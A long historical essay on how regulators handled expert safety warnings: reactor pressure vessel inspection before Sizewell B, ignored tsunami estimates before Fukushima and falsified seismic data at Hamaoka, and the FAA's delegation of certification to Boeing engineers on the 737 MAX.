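By the time of the May debate, a team under Walter Marshall, a physicist who directed the Atomic Energy Authority's laboratory at Harwell, had visited the United States to study PWR vessels and produced a three-page interim report. According to the opposition's energy spokesman, Patrick Jenkin, the team provisionally thought the vessels should be safe, given very strict quality control and further work on two points. But this view covered "normal, upset and test conditions". American design rules had separate categories for more serious accidents, including those in which cold water might flood a hot vessel.

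The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which licensed reactors and was separate from the CEGB, also refused to be hurried. Its chief inspector told the select committee that he was starting from scratch and would need about two years to examine a firm proposal. Jenkin, who was keen to keep the PWR as an option, asked whether Marshall's findings might shorten the examination.

In July 1974 the government chose a British design instead, the steam-generating heavy water reactor. It held its fuel in many separate pressure tubes, so it had no single large vessel to burst. The design soon proved expensive to develop at full size, and the government abandoned it in January 1978. The government then ordered two more gas-cooled stations and kept open the option of a PWR.

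Marshall's group published its first full report in 1976. The group accepted that manufacturers could make sufficiently reliable vessels but asked for better inspection and more research. That October the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that the Atomic Energy Authority was considering what further work on vessel steels the recommendations required (Hansard, 1976). In 1977 the inspectorate advised that it saw no fundamental safety reason to rule out a PWR.

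The second report, in June 1982, covered manufacture and inspection in much more detail. Makers could reduce the number of welds, where cracks are most likely, by building the vessel from large forged rings instead of curved plates. They could also choose steel with little copper and control the heating and welding processes that had caused cracks in some early vessels.

By then Marshall had become a leading supporter of the PWR, and in July 1982 he became chairman of the CEGB, which wanted to build one. The metallurgist Peter Hirsch took over the study group and led its later work. Although Marshall was not neutral, the group recommended more than the existing American inspection rules required, which suggests that its members either thought the extra work necessary or expected the inspectorate to insist on it.

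### Could inspectors find the cracks?

For its calculations, the Marshall group had to estimate how often ultrasonic inspection would miss a crack. Its formula implied that inspectors would miss about a third of cracks 10 mm deep, 6% of those 25 mm deep and just under 1% of those 50 mm deep. The formula's miss rate never fell below 0.5%, however deep the crack.

These rates were assumptions, which international trials then tested. In the PISC programme, which began in the mid-1970s, teams from several countries inspected the same thick, welded steel plates without knowing where the flaws were. The organisers then cut up the plates to check for the actual flaws. In the first results, teams that followed the standard American procedure missed or misjudged some large flaws, while teams using more sensitive methods did much better.

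In the early 1980s the Atomic Energy Authority ran its own trials at Risley in north-west England, with flaws more like those the Marshall group feared, including some just beneath the vessel's stainless steel lining. The best teams found nearly all the flaws that mattered. Later PISC trials also showed that good procedures could find large cracks reliably. But the teams in these trials worked on test plates and knew someone would check their answers. An inspector of a real vessel has to examine awkward shapes and read long scans that mostly show nothing. Once the reactor has run, machines must do much of the work because of the radiation.

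In response, the Authority set up an Inspection Validation Centre at Risley to test the inspectors. The centre gave inspection teams test blocks containing deliberate flaws and checked whether their equipment, procedures and staff could find them. For Sizewell B, separate teams would also inspect the same welds by different methods. If each team missed 6% of the cracks 25 mm deep, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 0.4%. Using different methods mattered because the second inspection would add much less if both teams had trouble with the same kind of crack.

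Cottrell had asked for "effective" inspection, and this programme tested whether inspection was effective. He seems to have accepted the result. He later served until 1999 on the technical group that advised on the strength of nuclear structures. He would hardly have spent years on such work if he still thought that better practice could not make the vessels safe, though he may have kept some doubts.

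### Sizewell B

The CEGB chose a site next to an older nuclear station, near the town of Leiston. Sir Harwood Harrison, who represented the area in 1974, had told the Commons that his constituents were desperately worried about an American reactor. The county council had hired Professor Leslie, a nuclear engineer at the University of London, who thought an American reactor far riskier than a British one.

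A public inquiry into the proposal opened in January 1983 under Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, and sat for 340 days. The CEGB argued that the vessel was so well designed, made and inspected that its failure was "incredible". The ACRS had used the same word in 1965 to describe what designers assumed. By the 1980s the CEGB had to support the claim with fracture calculations, controls on manufacture and evidence from the inspection trials.

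No one could confirm the claim from experience. The board was aiming for a chance of failure of less than 1 in 10 million a year, and the world's reactors have not run for nearly long enough to measure a rate that low. Calculations could help, but they depended on guesses about the rarest and largest cracks, for which there was the least data. The argument therefore also relied on quality control and repeated inspection, much as Cottrell had said it would have to.

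Layfield reported that he expected the station to be safe enough for its risks to be tolerable if it brought the expected economic benefit. He left detailed approval to the inspectorate. The government consented in March 1987, and the station came online in 1995, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Delivering nuclear power* (2023).

The focus on the vessel may have drawn attention away from other safety problems. *Out of the frying pan into the PWR* (1978), an article in *Nature*, noted that the campaign group Friends of the Earth had long placed vessel rupture far down its list of serious safety problems with the design. A year later, part of the core melted in the accident at Three Mile Island, a PWR, but the vessel held.

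### Why Cottrell's warning carried weight

Cottrell's doubts were useful to people who already opposed the American reactor. In a parliamentary question, the MP David Price called the select committee's report a useful corrective to the CEGB's "apparent obsession" with such reactors (Hansard, 1974). Other MPs spoke of jobs in their constituencies, British engineering and the balance of payments. Airey Neave, who had chaired the full committee, declared an interest in a boiler-making group with a stake in the nuclear industry. He argued that even if Marshall found the vessels safe, a British reactor with pressure tubes might be the better choice.

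That support helps explain why the warning was so prominent in 1974, but not why its influence lasted. By 1982 the rival reactor had been abandoned, and the government and the CEGB both wanted a PWR. Howell, who had summarised Cottrell's conditions in the Commons, had announced a PWR programme as energy secretary in December 1979. Yet the inspection requirements became stricter, which suggests that the influence of Cottrell's argument did not depend only on its usefulness to the rival reactor's supporters.

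Cottrell's reputation got him a hearing, but the precision of his claim probably did more to keep the issue under discussion. A general complaint that the PWR was unsafe would have been easy to answer with a general assurance. Cottrell had named a way for the vessel to fail and the measures that might prevent it, so Marshall's group could calculate how deep a crack would have to be, and the trials could show whether inspectors would find it. Lane's memo on Fontenelle had been just as precise, but he had no regulator to take it up. In Cottrell's case, the inspectorate could refuse a licence, so the CEGB needed an answer that would satisfy the inspectorate as well as its own engineers.

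It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Cottrell. The inspectorate was already following American research on vessels, and in 1972 the government had asked for assurance on the safety of light water reactors, which include the PWR. Engineers would have had to deal with embrittlement and missed cracks in any case. The select committee's influence is easier to trace, because it made Cottrell's doubts public before ministers chose a reactor. But MPs had learned of his paper by luck and had to ask for it.

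## Japanese seismologists and the Fukushima plant, 1997–2026

Alan Cottrell's warning about steel had a lasting effect in Britain partly because a separate inspectorate could refuse a licence. Japan had no such regulator before 2011. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, reviewed NISA's work but could only advise.

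Decisions about earthquakes involved even more groups. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, where seismologists estimated where large earthquakes might strike. Engineers then decided what each plant had to withstand. For tsunamis, they used a method written by a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body.

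On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Government seismologists had given the company reason to consider such a wave more than eight years earlier.

### Ishibashi's warning

In October 1997 Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist at Kobe University, published an article in the journal *Kagaku* about what he called *genpatsu-shinsai*, a combined nuclear and earthquake disaster. He argued that a great earthquake could damage several safety systems at once. If it cut the outside power supply and the emergency generators also failed, the core might melt, and radiation would keep rescuers away from earthquake victims. His main example was Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's coastal plant south-west of Tokyo. In 1976 he had warned of a great earthquake in the area where it stands.

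Officials in Shizuoka, the prefecture where the Hamaoka nuclear plant is located, asked nuclear specialists to comment. Haruki Madarame, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tokyo, replied that Ishibashi seemed to be well known for his work on earthquakes, but that he himself had never heard of Ishibashi in the nuclear field. Another professor at the university objected that Ishibashi had written about matters outside his expertise.

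The objection was partly fair, since a seismologist has no special knowledge of emergency generators, but the question also required knowledge of earthquakes, in which reactor engineers had no special expertise. In 2007 Madarame testified for Chubu Electric in a lawsuit over Hamaoka. Asked about two emergency generators failing together, he said that designers had to draw the line somewhere or they could never build anything. By 2011 he chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, and after the accident he told parliament that the line had been drawn in the wrong place.

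Ishibashi also served on the government panel that revised the earthquake guidelines for nuclear plants. He resigned at its last meeting, in August 2006, and called the process unscientific. Eleven of the panel's 19 members also sat on committees of the Japan Electric Association, an industry body.

His 1997 article described much of what later happened at Fukushima, but it was mainly about a different plant and did not estimate how likely the disaster was. In 2002, other seismologists published an estimate that engineers could use for Fukushima.

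### Two views of the same coast

The civil engineers published their method in February 2002. More than half the committee's members came from utilities or organisations close to them, and the utilities paid for the research. Engineers using the method started with the largest known tsunamis in each stretch of sea. They then varied the position, angle and depth of the fault in a computer model and took the highest resulting wave. This allowed for errors in reconstructing past earthquakes, but not for a large earthquake in a place with no record of one, such as the sea off Fukushima.

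In July 2002 a group of government seismologists under Kunihiko Shimazaki, of the University of Tokyo, reported on "tsunami earthquakes", which produce much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. The group counted three in about 400 years along the Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another, and concluded that the next could occur anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima.

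Three earthquakes in 400 years is one every 133 years, or about a 20% chance in any 30-year period. Each earthquake would break about a quarter of the trench, so any given stretch would have one about every 530 years, or about a 6% chance in 30 years. At that rate, a stretch would have a 47% chance of having none in 400 years. The lack of a recorded one off Fukushima was therefore weak evidence that the area was safe.

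NISA noticed the discrepancy that August and asked TEPCO to simulate a tsunami from an earthquake off Fukushima. According to The Japan Times, Shuji Kawahara, who then headed NISA's earthquake safety team, later testified that the company had refused. TEPCO objected to the time and cost, and to what it considered weak scientific evidence. It also consulted Kenji Satake, a tsunami specialist in the government's group, who replied that he did not know which view was right. NISA did not insist on the simulation.

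### The calculation of 2008

The simulation took place six years later, after the revised guidelines of 2006 required utilities to recheck their plants. In *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter in a ten-year review of the accident, Okuyama uses trial testimony and prosecutors' records to reconstruct what followed. TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to use the seismologists' assessment. In the spring of 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant.

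The plant's seawater pumps, which carried away the reactors' heat, stood 4 metres above sea level, and the main buildings at 10 metres. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) gives the design heights and the 2011 measurements. The other two calculations in the table are TEPCO's, from 2008.

| Basis of the figure | Height at the plant |
|---|---|
| Original licence | 3.1 m |
| Civil engineers' method, 2002 | 5.7 m |
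| 2008 calculation, repeat of the 869 tsunami | About 9 m |
| 2008 calculation, seismologists' assessment with a wave like that of 1677 | 13.6 m |
| 2008 calculation, seismologists' assessment with a wave like that of 1896 | 15.7 m |
| Tsunami of 2011, just before the shore | 13.1 m |
| Tsunami of 2011, on the site | 14–15 m in many areas, over 17 m in a few |

TEPCO had adopted the 5.7-metre figure voluntarily. Acton and Hibbs point out that NISA never reviewed it, even though it was 1.7 metres above the level of the pumps.

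The civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall, which would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years. On 31 July 2008 they presented the problem to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the seismologists' assessment, and to keep the existing design height until the society had finished. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as a way to gain time.

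Muto and the managers above the civil engineers were mostly reactor specialists. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and later led the response to the accident, said he was almost an amateur on tsunamis. He told investigators that academics could call such a wave possible as much as they liked, but that this was not enough to base a design on. His deputy admitted to prosecutors that they had no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the civil engineers' judgement.

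The postponement also delayed cheaper measures. In July 2009 Sakai's group proposed a joint team of specialists in pumps, electrical equipment and buildings. Another manager asked how they could give busy manufacturers a problem to work on when no one had agreed on a water level. Sakai had to agree, because Muto's decision had left the level undecided.

### Okamura and the tsunami of 869

Meanwhile, a NISA panel of outside experts was reviewing TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety. One member, Yukinobu Okamura, led research on active faults at a government institute. His colleagues had studied sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried kilometres inland on the coast north of the plant.

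On 24 June 2009 Okamura asked why TEPCO had based part of its analysis on a 1938 earthquake and had not mentioned the far larger one of 869. A TEPCO representative answered that historical records showed little damage from the shaking in 869. Okamura replied that the 869 tsunami had been on a completely different scale from the one in 1938, and that he could not accept the omission. A NISA official said the agency would deal with tsunamis when TEPCO submitted its final report.

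The panel returned to the subject on 13 July. By then a calculation had shown that shaking from a repeat of the 869 earthquake would stay within the plant's design limit. NISA approved the interim report on 21 July, adding that the company should respond appropriately to further research on that earthquake.

Okamura had received a hearing and a partial answer. The approval was consistent with the scope of the interim report, which covered shaking and left tsunamis for later. But NISA set no firm deadline for the tsunami review and required no protection in the meantime. The final report had been due in 2009, but TEPCO later planned to finish it in 2016.

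In early 2011 the government's seismologists were preparing a new edition of their assessment that warned of large tsunamis like the one in 869. Okuyama describes a private meeting on 3 March at which TEPCO and other utilities asked education ministry officials to change the wording, so that nobody could read it as saying that the earthquakes behind such tsunamis had occurred repeatedly. By 8 March the officials had added a statement that there was not enough data to tell. TEPCO had given NISA its 2008 results on 7 March, four days before the earthquake.

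### Was the science too unsettled to act on?

TEPCO has maintained that its precautions were reasonable given the knowledge of the time. It argues mainly that scientists had not agreed on a "wave source model", meaning the location, size and movement of the fault that would produce the tsunami. Engineers need such a model to calculate how high a seawall must be.

There was real disagreement about the risk. In 2003 the government's earthquake headquarters graded its confidence in the location and probability of these earthquakes as C, or somewhat low, on a scale from A to D. The government's disaster planners did not plan for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO searched the Fukushima coast for old tsunami deposits and found them north of the plant but not to the south. Nobody had predicted an earthquake as large as the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011.

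But the choice among the newer models mattered less than this defence implies. In all three of the 2008 calculations in the table, the water rose above the pumps, and in two it rose above the ground around the reactor buildings. TEPCO's engineers could therefore see that the plant had a problem before they knew the exact size of the wave. One of them, Toshimichi Kaneto, testified that he had expected the society's study to confirm the need for countermeasures.

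The low confidence grade didn't make the risk negligible either. The American Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. If such a tsunami struck once in 530 years and caused a meltdown, the annual chance would be nearly 40 times as high. Someone who gave the seismologists only a 1 in 10 chance of being right would still have had to plan for a risk nearly four times the study's figure.

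Some useful measures did not depend on the wave's exact height. Acton and Hibbs list watertight bunkers for batteries and generators, generators on higher ground and better protection for the pumps. European operators had strengthened their plants against flooding after a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and the Japanese industry knew about it. The US reactor safety committee had recommended similar protection for emergency power in its 1964 letter on Malibu.

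The Tokai 2 plant, about 110 kilometres down the coast, is a rough comparison. In 2007 the prefecture published its own tsunami estimate, and in response the plant's owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in where work was unfinished and disabled one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept running and the reactor cooled safely. A wall of that height would not have protected Fukushima Daiichi, but Tokai 2 shows that a utility could act on an outside estimate before all the experts agreed.

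### The parliamentary inquiry

In July 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made. It found that the regulators had become captive to the industry, because they relied on the utilities for expertise and gave way when the utilities resisted new rules. In passages that Okuyama quotes, the commission accused TEPCO of using its influence over the regulators while leaving responsibility for safety to them.

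Ishibashi was one of the commission's ten members. He had warned about such a disaster for 15 years and had resigned from an official panel in protest, so he could hardly be neutral about the people who had dismissed his warnings. His presence may have influenced the commission's suggestion that the earthquake had damaged important equipment at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The new regulator examined and rejected that suggestion in 2014.

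The finding of regulatory capture has stronger support. Four months before the commission reported, Acton and Hibbs similarly concluded that NISA lacked independence from both the industry and the agencies that promoted nuclear power. They also blamed professional divisions that made nuclear officials unwilling to take advice from experts in other fields. Both reports came before the trial testimony, which shows a similar division inside TEPCO, where reactor engineers overruled civil engineers. A more independent regulator would not have removed that division, although it might have made TEPCO complete the tsunami review sooner.

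### A seismologist as regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012, and most of the new agency's first staff came from NISA. The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners with parliament's consent, and no minister can direct their safety decisions. Its 2013 rules apply to existing plants as well as new ones, so a utility cannot restart an old reactor by showing that it met earlier standards.

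Shimazaki, who had led the work on the 2002 assessment, became one of the first commissioners, so he could now make decisions as well as give advice. At the Oi plant on the Sea of Japan, his review led Kansai Electric to assume that three nearby faults might break together and that they began closer to the surface. The company raised the level of shaking the plant was designed to withstand from 700 to 856 gal. The gal is a unit of acceleration, and gravity is 981 gal.

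Utilities and some politicians had complained that he was too strict. The government let his two-year term expire in September 2014 and replaced him with another earth scientist, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, so it is not clear that he was removed for unwelcome advice. In 2023 Ishiwatari cast the only vote against new rules that would let reactors run for more than 60 years, which the other four commissioners approved. He also led the review of Tsuruga 2, a reactor that might have an active fault beneath it. The NRA rejected the reactor's restart in November 2024, its first such refusal.

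### The dispute over Oi

In 2016 Shimazaki challenged a decision on the Oi plant that he had helped to shape. Seismologists can estimate an earthquake's size, its "seismic moment", from the area of the fault that breaks. In the formula used for Oi, the moment grows with the square of the area, so an engineer who assumes half the true area gets a quarter of the true moment. Shimazaki argued that estimates made before an earthquake tend to be too small for steep faults, because part of the fault is hidden underground. He cited the Kumamoto earthquakes that April as new evidence.

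The NRA's commissioners met Shimazaki in June and asked their staff to recalculate. With a different formula, the staff got 644 gal, which was below the approved 856. Shimazaki replied that the comparison was misleading, because the staff's calculation with the original formula had given 356 gal, so changing the formula had multiplied the result by 1.8. Multiplying the approved figure by the same amount would give about 1,550 gal.

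The staff then said that their recalculation had combined incompatible methods, and the NRA kept the approved figure. Kojiro Irikura, who helped develop the formula, argued that it worked well if engineers used the full area of the fault. Kansai Electric had already assumed a larger fault than its surveys showed. No earthquake on those faults has yet tested either view.

The NRA handled the challenge more openly than NISA had handled Okamura's. It met Shimazaki, published the new numbers and gave reasons within about six weeks. But it was judging its own earlier decision, and it disowned a calculation only after Shimazaki had shown that the result might be unfavourable. In December 2020 the Osaka District Court annulled the approval of Oi's reactors on a related point. The formula gives an average, and the court ruled that the NRA had not properly considered whether to add a margin for the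 variation of real earthquakes around it. The government appealed, and the ruling did not stop the reactors.

### The court cases over Fukushima

The courts have mostly refused to hold individuals or the government liable for the accident. In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected evacuees' claims against the state, by three votes to one according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered protection based on the 2008 calculation, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for the wave in that calculation, and the larger wave of 2011 would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge thought the order could also have led to watertight buildings.

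In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court followed similar reasoning in another case and held that officials could not have foreseen a tsunami like the one in 869 rising above the level of the site. The Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine such cases on 22 January 2026, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, an article on Nippon.com. TEPCO still had to pay damages to the evacuees.

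The criminal case against its executives also ended on 11 March 2025, when the acquittals of Muto and a fellow former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro, became final (Japan Times, 2025). The court had dismissed the case against the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, after he died in October 2024. The law professor Masahide Maeda (2025) considered the outcome predictable from earlier Japanese negligence cases. The judges had asked whether the executives could foresee the tsunami clearly enough to be obliged to shut the plant down, which is a much harder test to meet than whether they should have started work on protecting it.

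Shareholders had more success at first. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the judges found "considerable scientific reliability" in the seismologists' assessment, because leading researchers had compiled it. The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment on 6 June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment did not give the company enough basis to start construction quickly. The shareholders' lawyers said they would appeal, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled as of late 2026.

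Under the High Court's distinction, a company should respect official scientific advice, but its directors may owe no damages if they postpone acting on it and a disaster follows.

### False data at Hamaoka

In 2011, Chubu Electric complied with a government request to shut down Hamaoka, the plant Ishibashi had warned about in 1997. It later applied to restart two reactors. The NRA broadly approved the company's estimate of the strongest likely shaking in September 2023 and its tsunami estimate in October 2024, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). The approved shaking estimate was 1,200 gal, according to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

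That figure rested on manipulated data. Chubu had told the NRA that it produced sets of 20 simulated earthquake waves and chose the wave closest to the average of each set. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found employees had picked the wave they wanted first, and then chosen 19 others that made it look average. The lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

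A hypothetical example shows why this was hard to detect. Suppose several hundred simulated waves average 1,000 gal. An employee picks an 850-gal wave and adds 19 others between 750 and 950 gal. All 20 come from real calculations, and the chosen wave is close to their average. A reviewer who sees only those 20 cannot know about the rest.

The committee concluded that the falsification began by about 2012. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that senior managers dismissed concerns whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021. The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation. But it found that top managers had harshly reprimanded the restart team over delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026).

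The NRA began to investigate only after a whistleblower contacted it in February 2025. It suspended the review that December, after Chubu admitted the problem. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct "outrageous", according to Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). In July 2026, NRA staff said Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began, and Yamanaka told reporters he suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

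In September the president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications, although it plans to apply again. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that on 26 November the company submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives.

The NRA was legally independent, unlike NISA, and had earth scientists among its commissioners, but it broadly approved the false estimate. Its reviewers depended on the applicant to tell them which calculations it had run. If they had demanded every simulation, or run some themselves, they might have found the manipulation without a whistleblower.

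## Aircraft certified by the manufacturer's own engineers, 2005–2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether new aircraft are safe enough to carry passengers, relies on manufacturers even more heavily than Japan's nuclear regulator relied on Chubu Electric. It authorises a company's own employees to make safety findings on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led to several investigations of delegation.

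### Who appoints, pays and supervises

Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s. For decades the FAA and its predecessors relied on individual engineers employed by the manufacturers. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, describes them as senior staff, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience, who worked on the same aircraft they assessed. The manufacturer paid them and usually nominated them, but the FAA chose them, trained them and oversaw their work.

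In 2005 the FAA set up a programme that authorises a whole company, which then selects its own representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing appointed, paid and managed about 1,500 representatives with little involvement from the FAA. According to the report, Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer.

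The FAA still writes the rules, decides which findings to delegate and issues the type certificate, its formal approval of a design. It is supposed to have its own staff review new or safety-critical features. In 2013 it delegated about a third of the certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing (28 of 87). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 87% (79 of 91).

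### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

John Downer, who studies the regulation of technology, argues that the FAA alone could not judge a modern airliner, even with unlimited money. One of his examples is the test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. The rules call for the birds to strike the engine at its most vulnerable point, so someone has to decide where that is. That depends on the shape of the blades, the weight of the birds and the speed of impact.

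The FAA set the speed for the engine bird-strike test at 200 knots. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected that aircraft often hit birds at higher speeds. The FAA replied that a faster strike could be a gentler test, because each blade would cut off a smaller slice of the bird. The union doubted that anyone had proved this. Deciding which speed tests an engine hardest takes judgement as well as measurement, and the engineers who designed the engine have the most relevant experience.

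Regulators therefore assess whether the people who built the aircraft are competent and honest, which Downer calls "second-order" regulation. They learn which engineers other engineers trust and who has doubts about a design. Downer still considers this real oversight, because the FAA can assess these engineers in a way the public cannot.

Outside experts are at a disadvantage when a regulator settles technical disputes by deciding whose judgement to trust, because a critic the industry's engineers do not know may lose before anyone examines the argument. Haruki Madarame dismissed Katsuhiko Ishibashi's warning about Hamaoka in much this way, saying he had never heard of Ishibashi in the nuclear field. Insiders may also define the problem too narrowly. Downer notes that campaigners for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats struggled to get a hearing from an agency that defined a safe aircraft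 as one that doesn't crash.

Downer mostly describes the older system, in which the FAA chose the representatives and dealt with them directly. Once Boeing chose them and controlled their contact with the agency, the FAA knew less about both the representatives and the aircraft.

### The case for delegation

Certifying an airliner requires far more safety findings than the FAA's staff could make. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. To do that work itself, the government would need engineering staff and expertise close to the industry's own.

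A lack of expertise is a harder problem than a lack of staff. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that the agency's staff did not know the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400 well enough to be useful in testing it, so the agency had to delegate almost all of that work. Official reviews have repeatedly criticised how the FAA managed delegation but concluded that the agency could not do without it.

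Manufacturers also have strong reasons to build safe aircraft. After several accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. But manufacturers face pressure to meet deadlines and keep costs down, and an unsafe decision may save money for years before an accident happens.

The safety record is the strongest evidence for the system. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew about 90 million flights and lost one passenger in an accident. That figure excludes the first MAX crash, also in 2018, because the airline was Indonesian. The record reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as the certification of designs.

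If a design depends on pilots correcting a fault within seconds, an accident can be attributed to either the design or human error. Older figures quoted by Downer may therefore understate the role of design. Of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 with a known cause, investigators attributed 12.5% to the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7% to human error.

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2016) argues that people can know how reliable jetliners are in a way they cannot with reactors. Airliners make millions of flights, and manufacturers usually change proven designs slowly, so people can infer a good deal about a new model from experience with the previous one. This reasoning is weaker for a new feature. Earlier 737s had flown for half a century, but without the software that contributed to both MAX crashes.

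### How the MAX software changed

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

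The first version of the software was for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only if sensors detected both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing then found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let the software act at low speed, without the acceleration signal, and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

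The software took the wing's angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. The chief project engineer later told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

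Boeing assumed in its safety analysis, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. It therefore classed the failure in normal flight as "major", meaning it would add to the crew's work and reduce safety margins. The FAA's rules forbid designs in which a single fault could cause a "catastrophic" failure, one likely to destroy the aircraft. That rule does not cover "major" failures, so the assumption about pilots helped justify using one sensor.

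Boeing had evidence against the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in November 2012, and judged the result "catastrophic". One slow response doesn't show how a typical pilot would react, but a safety analysis has to allow for slow pilots. The test took place before the redesign made the software more powerful.

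The final version moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second. In four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, and in just over nine it would reach the full 2.5 degrees. A pilot who took 10 seconds to respond would have more than twice as much movement to correct than one who took four, in an aircraft that was diving faster.

On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS activate more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots faced four activations in about six minutes. Several other warnings also made it harder for them to identify the problem than in a planned test.

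### What the FAA's specialists knew

The FAA divided its work on the MAX among several offices, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what each office knew about the redesign.

| FAA office | Its work on the MAX | When it learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training | After the Lion Air crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing Boeing's representatives | After the Lion Air crash |
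| Aircraft Certification Office | Test flights | In 2016, during testing, but it did not tell the others |

A few hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the training specialists to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They agreed, unaware that the software had just become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. But in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

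Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting at Boeing, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The company decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the representatives working on the FAA's behalf agreed.

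Another representative asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and a test flight in 2016 raised a further concern when MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing colleagues explained these concerns away, and the representatives did not report them to the FAA. At least four representatives also knew about the 10-second result and did not tell the agency. The rules did not generally require them to report such concerns.

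Fear may help explain their silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure silenced these particular people, but delegation works only if representatives feel able to tell the FAA bad news about their employer.

### When managers overruled the specialists

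The committee described two disputes in which FAA specialists knew the facts and objected but their managers sided with Boeing, so better communication would not have solved every problem.

In one case, specialists wanted better protection for the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. They feared that fragments from a broken engine could cut it and leave the pilots unable to control the aircraft. Boeing argued that a redesign was impractical at that stage, and the managers accepted this.

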